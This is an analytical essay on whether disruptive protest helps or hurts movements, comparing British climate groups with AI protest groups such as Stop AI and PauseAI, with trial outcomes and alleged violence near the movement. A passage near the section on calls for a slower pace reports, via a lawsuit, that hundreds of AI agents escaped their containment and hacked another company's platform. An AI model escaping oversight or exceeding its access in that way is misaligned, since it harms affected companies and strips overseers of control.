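| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | silent | +0.16 (could be chance) |
| *They’re going too far* | distancing | +0.48 |
| *They’re going too far* | endorsing | +0.07 (could be chance) |

All seven figures are positive, but three may be due to chance, and the seven exclude the French and German experiments, which found no gain. The gains appeared when people read about two clearly different groups together, knew neither beforehand, and gave their opinions immediately. Outside experiments, people rarely learn about a movement this way. They hear about a blockade and then, weeks later, a petition, often through newspaper coverage hostile to both.

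The audience's sympathies matter too. In the fracking experiment, people who already cared about the environment reacted more strongly to each group's tactics, and in Germany the short-term benefit in readers' comments appeared only on the left. Simpson found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, but his participants judged invented groups that no politician had attacked. A radical flank is more likely to help a moderate group that mainly needs to please its own side than one that has to win over opponents.

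Researchers agree least about how violence changes the effect. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, concluded that a negative effect is more likely when the radicals are violent. Yet in both Simpson's climate experiment and Dasch's university experiment, the radicals were violent and the moderates gained. The reviewers think the public has to find the radicals' concerns understandable and their methods within moral limits, even if it dislikes the radicals themselves. Hendrik Meyer, a Hamburg researcher, suspects that Last Generation crossed such a limit without violence, because Germans treat the car as a "sacred cow".

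Chamberlain and Madsen also found that few studies report no effect. This may be due as much to publication bias as to the real effects of protest, since researchers who find no effect are less likely to write it up, and two of the larger experiments here found no gain for moderates.

Moderate groups that become more popular may still gain little practical support. Haines measured actual donations, while the newer studies mostly record what people say. Simpson's participants said they were more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or come to its events. In the M25 survey, however, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil liked Friends of the Earth more but were no more willing to sign a petition for it, donate to it or take part in its events.

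## What disruption has won, and what it has cost in court

Just Stop Oil's supporters climbed motorway gantries to press the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, and several of them went to prison for it. Their effect on policy is harder to study than their effect on public opinion, because nobody can observe what the government would have done from 2022 to 2025 without the protests.

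### Four ways a protest can backfire

Critics who call Just Stop Oil counterproductive can mean different things. Berglund and colleagues separate these claims by asking whether the group damaged public opinion or government policy, and whether it hurt its own demands or the climate movement. They used three years of British newspaper coverage, YouGov polls from 2021 to 2025, and two of their own surveys from summer 2023.

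| What might have got worse | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for climate policy | Concern about climate change held steady. Support for a ban on new licences fell in mid-2023 but had recovered by February 2025. | Not counterproductive |
| Public support for the climate movement | Only 16 percent liked Just Stop Oil (33 percent of Labour voters, 4 percent of Conservatives), but the survey did not ask about other groups. | Unclear |
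| Government climate policy | The Labour government kept its net zero policies, including a ban on new North Sea licences. | Not counterproductive |
| Government treatment of protesters | Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify new protest laws, and police used those laws mainly against the group. | Possibly counterproductive |

The finding on public support for climate policy is less secure than it looks. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed one. By the end of July, 42 percent told YouGov that the government was right to issue new licences, and 27 percent said it was wrong. Most of the change came from people who had voted Conservative in 2019. Berglund and colleagues attribute the change to ministers presenting new licences as a way to rely less on Russian energy. They doubt that Just Stop Oil changed many minds directly, because only 17 of the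 250 people in their smaller survey could say roughly what the group wanted.

But voters can turn against a policy because they associate it with an unpopular group, even if they don't know who first demanded it. During the argument over licences, Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The group's unpopularity gave opponents of its demand a useful line of attack for a few months. The polls later returned to roughly their May 2023 level, so any harm was temporary.

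Just Stop Oil did better at getting oil and gas licences into the news. In March 2023, 106 British press articles mentioned them, and in August 1,304 did. The increase followed a surge in coverage of the group, and the researchers think the two were probably linked. But the two main parties were also fighting over licences that summer, which would have made news without any protests. And as the group became better known, newspapers explained its demand less often. In the Guardian, one of the more sympathetic papers, 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil in April 2022 stated the demand clearly, but only two of 34 did in June 2023.

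### Did Just Stop Oil win its demand?

The most obvious reason the government adopted Just Stop Oil's policy on new licences is that a different party took power. Labour came out against new licences in 2023, won the general election in July 2024 and kept its promise. Voters had plenty of other reasons to remove the Conservatives after 14 years. Labour could also find support for the policy from more respectable sources. In 2021, the year before Just Stop Oil appeared, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a path to net zero emissions that included no new oil and gas fields.

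Labour's leaders gave the group no credit, and Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves both called it "pathetic". This is weak evidence about the group's influence, since politicians seldom thank unpopular protesters. The protests may have helped make licensing an issue on which every party needed a position. Berglund and colleagues seem right to conclude that it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different stance without the campaign.

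The victory is also limited, because a ban on new licences does not cancel old ones. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the government approved Rosebank, a North Sea project containing the equivalent of 500 million barrels of oil, in September 2023, at the height of the group's fame.

Stop AI's proposal cited the licence ban as proof that a tiny group can win through disruption. The record supports only the weaker claim that a tiny group may have drawn attention to an issue shortly before a party that agreed with it took office, and Stop AI has no comparable party waiting to govern.

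Insulate Britain had an easier demand, since hardly anyone objects to warmer homes. Its blockades were unpopular but put insulation in the news. The polls that Berglund and colleagues collected show no drop in climate concern during its campaign. In 2022 an energy minister accused the group of "standing in the way" of progress.

The group's blockades probably got people talking about insulation, but the link from there to government funding is a guess. In November 2022, a year after the blockades ended, the government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme and promised another £6 billion for energy efficiency from 2025. People who favour disruption can argue that the blockades made this spending more likely. But Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and gas prices had risen so far that the state was subsidising household bills, which gave the Treasury its own reason to reduce heat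 loss from homes. The money was also far too little to refit every home by 2030, as the group had demanded.

### Prison for planning a motorway blockade

The legal consequences of disruption are easier to document than its gains. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 made it an offence to cause a public nuisance intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Public Order Act 2023 added other offences, including locking on and interfering with key infrastructure such as major roads.

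The first of these laws was already before Parliament when Just Stop Oil emerged, so the group was not the original reason for them. Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain had already been frustrating the public for three years, and in February 2022 YouGov found that 63 percent of people supported the bill's measures against tactics such as blocking roads and marching slowly. Just Stop Oil did give ministers a current example to cite when they asked for more powers.

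In July 2024 a judge sentenced five people for conspiring to cause a public nuisance by planning the M25 gantry protests of November 2022. Hallam received five years and the others four years each. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years, two of the others' sentences to three years, and the remaining two to 30 months. Louise Lancaster, one of the five, talked about her time in prison in The Guardian's *‘Compassion and care are being stripped away’* (2025) and raised concerns about neurodivergent inmates still there.

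Hallam predicted in 2023 that jailing people for something as ordinary as walking down a road would backfire. The authorities did more or less that. Ruby Hamill, a 19-year-old Just Stop Oil supporter, spent time in prison for slow-marching, according to Index on Censorship. In the summer of 2023, only 29 percent of people surveyed by Berglund and colleagues thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road, and 39 percent wanted a minor punishment or none. But when a 2024 poll asked about prison sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had actually received, a majority approved. People seem to dislike jailing peaceful protesters in principle but accept it for a group they can't stand, which is the opposite of what Hallam needed.

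British judges can also prevent defendants from using a trial to argue their cause. In October 2023 two men, aged 21 and 18, sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library in Oxford. According to Just Stop Oil, the judge ruled out two of their possible defences before the trial. He suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, but warned that they might go to prison if convicted at trial. Both received suspended sentences in September 2026.

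### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI wanted a trial. Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner faced misdemeanour charges, including trespass, over their protests at OpenAI. They admitted blocking the doors and told KQED they were going to court to raise awareness. The group promised that, for the first time in history, a jury of ordinary people would consider the threat of extinction from AI.

It also wanted Sam Altman as a witness. After an investigator served him a subpoena on stage in November 2025, his lawyers asked the court to throw it out. On 21 November a judge left that decision to the eventual trial judge, and in December a court quashed it. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue the subpoena if the judge allowed a necessity defence.

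Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes a press conference Stop AI held on the steps of City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court. About 20 supporters attended, most of them in red, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn had learned her court date only the previous Thursday. She said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would ask to argue necessity.

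The necessity defence was always going to be difficult, because California law requires, among other things, an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative. The blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so it is hard to say what harm it prevented. Meanwhile, PauseAI US was campaigning legally against the same danger.

The judge probably let the jury hear at least part of the argument. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. According to the Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (ynet, 2026), the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. But lawyers can call an expert just to show that a defendant's beliefs are sincere, so Russell's testimony doesn't prove that the judge formally allowed the defence.

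In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. She said the verdict "made me disappointed in humans". Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the first count over free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn could have faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. The court sentenced her to 14 days, reduced to seven by good-time credit, beginning on 14 August. It also imposed fines and fees that she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

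The jail term got far more attention than the start of the trial. Kaufmyn, then 69, spoke from her cell in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. Reichstadter had spent time in the same jail the previous December, so Kaufmyn is more precisely the first known to have served a sentence. She talked about surveillance, the war in Gaza and lost jobs as well as extinction. A human rights group condemned her imprisonment in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026).

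Hallam had advised organisers to get a few people into prison before a big protest, and the coverage of Kaufmyn's week in jail slightly supports his advice. It's less clear that the coverage brought recruits. More than 100 people came to the protest outside Anthropic in November, five times as many as at City Hall, but some may have come because Anthropic was selling its shares that day and one of its researchers had recently resigned in alarm.

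Kaufmyn's co-defendants had not yet faced a jury when she stood trial. A judge had issued a warrant for Kirchner in November 2025 after he missed a hearing, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. At the press conference, Kaufmyn begged him over the livestream to get in touch. Reichstadter stood beside her, out of jail after police arrested him in December 2025 for allegedly breaking the order to stay away from OpenAI. His November 2026 arrest at Anthropic added another court date.

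Stop AI had meanwhile begun demonstrating outside City Hall. Kaufmyn explained that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies", which is close to Hallam's reason for confronting governments. She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's board of supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. The board can pass laws, though it has no power to ban AGI worldwide.

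### Penalties in San Francisco and London

Even after his appeal, Hallam's sentence was about 100 times as long as Kaufmyn's. But their offences were very different, since the M25 protests stopped traffic on a major motorway over several days, while Kaufmyn sat in front of a closed office. A fairer comparison is with the pro-Palestinian protesters who blocked San Francisco's Bay Bridge. In KQED's *Could Protesters Who Shut Down Golden Gate Bridge Be Charged*, a lawyer says 78 of them were paying a very small sum towards one person's medical bill. She thought it far-fetched to charge people with false imprisonment for blocking traffic, which was then being discussed for the Golden Gate Bridge protesters.

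British courts have also been severe with protesters who return to a site after a judge has told them not to. In November 2021 the High Court jailed nine Insulate Britain supporters for breaking an injunction against blocking the M25. Their sentences ranged from three to six months, all longer than Kaufmyn's.

AI activists in Britain have mostly kept to lawful marches, so no court there has yet dealt with an AI protest on the scale of the M25 blockade. If a group planned to shut the roads around Google DeepMind's London offices, its members could be prosecuted for the planning alone. Stop AI's willingness to go to jail depends partly on being in San Francisco, where a member has so far served one week in jail.

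### Has AI protest changed a company or a law?

No government has banned AGI, paused the training of frontier models or outlawed recursive self-improvement. The closest a company has come to a concession was in early March 2026, when demonstrators protested after OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier of AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that OpenAI was negotiating again to add more safeguards to its contract, after a first attempt had failed to reassure the public. OpenAI was evidently responding to public anger, but the demonstrators were only one part of the public. They were also protesting how the military would use AI, so a better contract would not have slowed AI development.

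Some protest organisers have since gone to court as plaintiffs. Irreplaceable, which organised October's "Freeze AI Now" protests, is one of four groups that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Filing a complaint let Irreplaceable put the dangers of AI before a San Francisco court without the arrests and trial that Stop AI's members went through to do the same. The lawsuit also asks the court to act against the companies, which Kaufmyn's jury could not have done even by acquitting her.

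### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Protesters can point to a change in what people inside the companies were asking for. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

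Amodei set out the details in November in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require frontier AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government would have the power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay addresses the same danger as the ban on recursive self-improvement that protesters outside Anthropic wanted that month.

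Protesters can argue from the timing that they influenced the employees' letter. About two weeks before it, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*), and some of the later signers may have seen them from the window.

But they also had a more alarming reason to sign. That same month, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not find out until days later. According to the complaint, later reports described AI companies investigating dozens, then thousands, of similar incidents. When Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development that summer, he too cited recent incidents, along with the risk of biological misuse, according to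 Khan. Irreplaceable organises protests, but its complaint opens with the escape, presumably because its lawyers thought a judge would find that more persuasive.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation, at least for the chief executives. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that self-serving hype about the July breach pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are meant to restrain. This explanation fits the employees less well, because many of them would presumably lose money if their companies grew more slowly.

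Testimony from people who signed the letter or drafted Amodei's proposals would be better evidence that protest contributed, especially if they had nothing to gain by praising the marchers. Internal messages would be better still, and the November lawsuit might eventually make some public. Researchers could also check whether employees at offices that protesters had visited were more likely to sign than colleagues doing similar work elsewhere, but protesters sometimes choose offices where they expect sympathy, which could bias the comparison.

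None of that evidence is public so far. The title of Amodei's essay echoes the title of the employees' letter, a small clue that he was answering his own industry's staff more than the street protesters. His plan would bind every frontier company at once, as Trazzi's conditional pause was meant to, but well before Trazzi's hunger strike, executives were already saying that they could not slow down alone.

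Protest might still have influenced the employees in ways they would not notice or admit. Trazzi talked to sympathetic staff at Google DeepMind, and a worried engineer may find it easier to sign a letter after seeing strangers give up a Saturday to protest over the same fear. But the best-documented influence was from the companies to the protest movement, since Miller credited Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with PauseAI UK's surge in supporters.

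## Violence at the edge of the movement and its effects

All the protest groups described so far reject violence against people. But police or prosecutors have linked two men who had been in contact with these groups to alleged threats or attacks, one in November 2025 and the other in April 2026. Most public information about both cases comes from the authorities and former colleagues, and the men have said little.

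### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

The trouble at Stop AI apparently began with an argument over money. In a public statement, the group said that Kirchner, one of its two founders, had assaulted another member for refusing him access to its funds. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, the group's elected leader. Kirchner had also allegedly renounced nonviolence, and Hall feared that he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. The group kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police what it feared and expelled him. Members say that when they met him later on the day of the alleged assault, he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They last heard from him on the evening of 20 November 2025. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked, with no sign of him.

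Just before 11 a.m. that Friday, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. Callers said Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people", according to Goldman. WIRED cites a police scanner recording in which he was said to have possibly bought weapons. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside, take off their badges when they left, and avoid clothes with the company's logo. Its security team later said it saw no sign of an active threat.

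No attack followed. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that Kirchner owned a weapon. He had posted online that morning that he was no longer part of the group, but he is not known to have answered the allegations. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. A judge issued a warrant for him in November 2025 because he missed a hearing about the blockades, not because of the alleged threat.

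Stop AI disavowed its founder's actions, warned security staff at the major American AI companies, and asked him to let his friends know he was all right. Its statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found this badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety. The complaint is fair, although the group had just reported him to the police and to the companies it wanted to close. PauseAI US condemned the threat and distanced itself from Stop AI.

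### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, names the attacker as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a Texan then aged 20. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document.

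According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama wrote in the document that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Another part was about "our impending extinction". He also addressed a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries a sentence of five to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the region's chief federal prosecutor as saying he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. State prosecutors brought eight charges, including two of attempted murder.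 He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

At a bail hearing that month, covered in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the prosecutor said the suspect had spent weeks planning, obtained a gun and driven from Texas to kill Altman. His public defender, Diamond Ward, described a community college student who worked at a pizzeria, had no criminal record, and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February for problems that included psychosis. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public. The district attorney had earlier said there was no evidence of mental illness, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

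On 8 July a court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, or treatment instead of prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers were not seeking diversion at that point, but said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police may also have been looking for a second person. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

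Moreno-Gama had some contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI, but neither counts him as a member. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call for violence. In one, on 3 December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

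Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and is PauseAI's largest single funder. The institute's president said that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate (WTOP, 2026). Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke, and she was asked about the suspect when she landed. She told Goldman that PauseAI was being "really smeared with a connection to this event".

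### Whether warnings of extinction radicalise people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the connection extends beyond membership. She told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower does something extreme, even if none of those people called for violence. One of her examples is a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left. The interviewer is John Sherman, the podcast host who had talked about burning down AI labs. Moreno-Gama had also written that "we are close to midnight", but this doesn't show that he saw the film, because the Doomsday Clock made that image a cliché decades ago.

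The best evidence for her view is the document that police say Moreno-Gama was carrying. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". Hunger strikers and people who accept arrest also want to prove their sincerity, but by suffering themselves. Stop AI's argument that a small crime is justified to prevent extinction has a similar weakness, because it gives no reason to stop at small crimes. The group has separately committed to nonviolence, but someone could abandon that commitment and keep the argument.

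Some of the movement's language also goes beyond warning people. Transformer reported that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference and called the speaker, who chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a murderer. Calling a named man a murderer seems more likely to get him hurt than saying that AI has a 19 percent chance of causing extinction, and campaigners could still give that warning without the insult.

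Weiss-Blatt's theory, though, applies to far too many people to explain the violence. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and a great many people have since heard similar warnings without attacking anyone. If the defence is right about psychosis, Moreno-Gama might have fixed on a different fear at another time. The theory also doesn't address what people who believe the danger is real should do. They can avoid exaggerating it, but they can hardly keep quiet just because a few listeners may react dangerously.

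Commentators have predicted poorly where the danger would come from. Émile Torres, a critic of the AI safety movement, warned in 2025 that members of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of AI safety, might start to talk about targeted killings. Torres mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings for this risk. But the alleged threat that November came from Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, which Torres publicly supported and which had criticised Yudkowsky on social media. Stop AI, and then Torres, denounced Kirchner's actions.

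Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want it regulated or paused. He thinks that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and that ignoring them is riskier than engaging with them. He cites the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

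Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, thinks her group makes violence less likely. She said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do."

Kirchner's case is awkward for her. He had co-founded a protest group, blockaded OpenAI and was awaiting trial, so he was already deeply involved in nonviolent action when he allegedly turned against nonviolence. But because he belonged to a group, his colleagues noticed the change, kept him from its money and called the police. Moreno-Gama had no such colleagues in Stop AI. The forum's rule against violent talk protected the forum, but after he left, its members had little chance of noticing what he did next.

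### What repeated failure does to protesters

Lubrano's point about the Luddites suggests that people become more extreme when authorities keep ignoring them. Researchers can't easily follow real protesters through years of defeat, so *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer simulation of 1,000 protesters. The simulated protesters were linked in something like a social media network, and all began with conventional tactics such as petitions and peaceful marches.

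At each of 10,000 steps, an authority signalled to the protesters that their movement had succeeded or failed. Protesters could accept a failure or reinterpret it as a success, for instance by deciding the campaign had lost the vote but built a movement. Neighbours in the network could also persuade each other to reinterpret failures. The protesters then became more or less committed and decided whether to keep protesting and whether to change tactics. The researchers estimated the strength of these reactions from nine earlier experiments, in which 1,663 people imagined that they had protested and learned that their movement had won or lost.

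In the harshest scenario described in detail, the authority signalled failure 80 percent of the time and protesters found it hard to see failure as anything else. By the end, 79 percent of them were inactive but would have used radical tactics if they had returned, and 14 percent were still protesting conventionally. In the simulation, mostly the same protesters gave up and radicalised, although the paper's title might suggest that some do one and some the other. With those conditions reversed, nearly all the inactive protesters favoured conventional tactics, but 31 percent of all protesters were active and kept switching between conventional and radical methods. Across a wide range of failure rates, protesters who settled on radical tactics and stayed active never made up more than 4 percent.

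Thomas and colleagues count civil disobedience as radical, along with sabotage and other illegal action. By that definition, Kirchner became a radical when he first sat down in OpenAI's doorway, and the simulation can't show why someone would go from civil disobedience to threatening lives. It also leaves out what might prompt an inactive radical to act, which the researchers suggest adding in future.

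The more useful result for AI groups is that protesters' beliefs about failure mattered as well as failure itself. When protesters could easily find something to call a success, the mass of inactive radicals never appeared, even if the authority nearly always refused them. PauseAI UK gives its members such successes when it celebrates a parliamentary debate. Stop AI told supporters that there might be only a year or two left, and failure is very hard to reinterpret once a deadline like that passes.

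Moreno-Gama's story can be made to fit the simulation. The San Mateo Daily Journal quotes Ward as saying that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. If he later attacked Altman's home, he might have been one of the simulation's inactive radicals, waiting for a trigger. But the same lawyer blames a mental health crisis, which could explain the attack without any political disappointment.

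### What violence does to peaceful groups

The most hopeful result for moderates comes from the university food experiment by Dasch and colleagues. Support for the peaceful students averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the radical students were violent, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. Even this large gain only raised support to about the middle of the scale.

Kane failed to reproduce that gain, even though his participants noticed the violence and rated the violent group as more radical. Support for the peaceful group barely changed in his small sample.

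In both versions, participants read an article that set out which group had done what. The news about the attack on Altman's home was more confusing. Reporters found that the suspect had posted on one group's server and visited another's forum, and the two groups have similar names. That makes guilt by association more likely than it was in the experiments. However, both groups condemned the attack within days, and in the Austrian experiment moderates benefited from a radical group only when they distanced themselves from it.

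In 2015, Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, some of which had an armed group fighting for a similar cause at the same time. The armed groups did not make the nonviolent campaigns more likely to win. Campaigns alongside an armed group tended to attract fewer participants, and smaller campaigns won less often, so the violence probably did some indirect harm. The effects varied by case, and in the Philippines in the 1980s, armed struggle seems to have both helped and hurt the movement against Ferdinand Marcos.

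Those campaigns were trying to bring down governments or win independence, and an organised guerrilla army is very different from one man with a bottle of petrol. PauseAI could still plausibly lose participants, because it relies on first-time campaigners who would be easy to scare off. There was no obvious sign of this in Britain, where tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK five months after the attack. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drove that surge, and more people might have joined without the attack. A survey before and after the attack, like the one around the M25 protests, could have tested this, but nobody seems to have run one.

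Violence probably does more damage to protests outside the companies' offices. Trazzi's best result in London was that sympathetic employees stopped to talk to him, and employees are less likely to stop for a stranger holding a sign if their employer has told them to hide their badges.

### The climate movement's record

The British climate groups have a much better record on violence against people than the AI protests do. Despite thousands of arrests, no supporter of Extinction Rebellion, Insulate Britain or Just Stop Oil is known to have planned to kill anyone for the cause. Protests over AI have involved far fewer people, but there have already been two cases of alleged threats or attacks on people's lives.

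There are reasons to expect a greater risk of violence over AI than over climate change. Climate change has billions of contributors, while a frightened person can easily come to believe that a few named AI executives are about to kill everyone. The deadlines are also shorter for AI. Hallam's insistence on nonviolence may have helped the climate groups, but Stop AI made a similar commitment and Kirchner did not keep to it.

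But the comparison depends heavily on who counts as part of a movement. Kirchner was plainly part of one, at least until his expulsion. Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on a public server in two years. If that is enough to make him part of the movement, then by the same standard the climate movement would be responsible for anyone who ever posted on an environmental forum. The gunman who murdered 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 took the title of his racist manifesto from Al Gore's climate film, and few people held climate campaigners responsible.

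Two cases can't settle whether Weiss-Blatt or Sizemore is right. That would require comparing equally frightened people inside and outside protest groups, or similar people who had and had not heard that extinction was near. Both men became known because something had allegedly gone wrong, and someone who considered violence but joined a march instead would never have made the news.

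## What the climate evidence predicts for AI activism

Nearly all the evidence on how the public reacts to disruptive protest comes from campaigns about the climate or animals. Applying it to AI means deciding which AI group corresponds to Just Stop Oil and which to Friends of the Earth, then checking whether the conditions that helped moderate groups also hold for AI.

### Which AI group is the radical flank?

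Stop AI and PauseAI are the most natural pair of radical and milder groups. Both want to halt the race towards AGI, but only Stop AI breaks the law. In Simpson's experiments, radical tactics slightly raised support for a milder group. In the Austrian experiment, the milder group gained support only when it criticised the radicals, as PauseAI US has done. The climate research therefore predicts a small gain for PauseAI. The similar names could prevent that gain, because someone who half-remembers a threat against OpenAI by "the stop AI people" may blame PauseAI.

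If the moderates are policy institutes that lobby for testing rules and safety standards, PauseAI becomes the radical group. Both obey the law, so they differ mainly in what they demand, and radical demands alone made no reliable difference in Simpson's experiments. That suggests PauseAI neither helps nor hurts the institutes much with the public. Leicht thinks even the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bodes badly for public engagement, but is also worried about politicians and their advisers, whom none of the climate experiments tested. Politicians and advisers may be better than the public at telling groups apart because they meet them, but they also have more to lose from being seen with the wrong group.

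The activists as a whole might also make AI company leaders who now ask for a slower pace look moderate. Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, for example, sounds mild beside a ban. Activists would welcome this effect if they see a delay as a step towards a pause, but not if they see it as a substitute for one. Climate research offers little guidance here because Friends of the Earth, unlike these leaders' companies, did not sell the product that activists opposed. The leaders also start at a disadvantage, since 74 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

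The heads of the largest companies could also make PauseAI's unchanged demand sound less extreme by saying that AI should slow down.

### How many people have heard of them?

Before the M25 blockade of November 2022, 87 percent of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Awareness of Stop AI and PauseAI is probably low, though no published poll appears to have measured it. Only one news outlet came to Stop AI's press conference before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial.

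AI protests are also small. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But small groups can still get publicity. Just Stop Oil made the news with only one or two people on each motorway gantry. Stop AI could probably do the same, though its members would risk much longer sentences than they have faced so far.

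The public also has to know the moderate group before it can warm to it. Friends of the Earth had been around for decades, while PauseAI dates from 2023. Being new may have one advantage, because people haven't yet made up their minds about PauseAI, whereas Joly's German readers probably had about Fridays for Future.

### A worked example

The change in the whole population's support for the moderates is roughly the rise in the share of people who know of the radical group, multiplied by the change in each newly aware person's support. For illustration, suppose each newly aware person's support rises by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, the gain in Simpson's climate experiment.

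| Illustrative case | Share who know the radical group | Change in average support for the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Famous group blocks a motorway (awareness as for Just Stop Oil, November 2022) | 87% to 92% | +0.2 points |
| Obscure group blocks an office door (invented figures) | 5% to 6% | +0.04 points |
| Obscure group becomes famous (awareness as for Extinction Rebellion, spring 2019) | 9% to 50% | +1.6 points |

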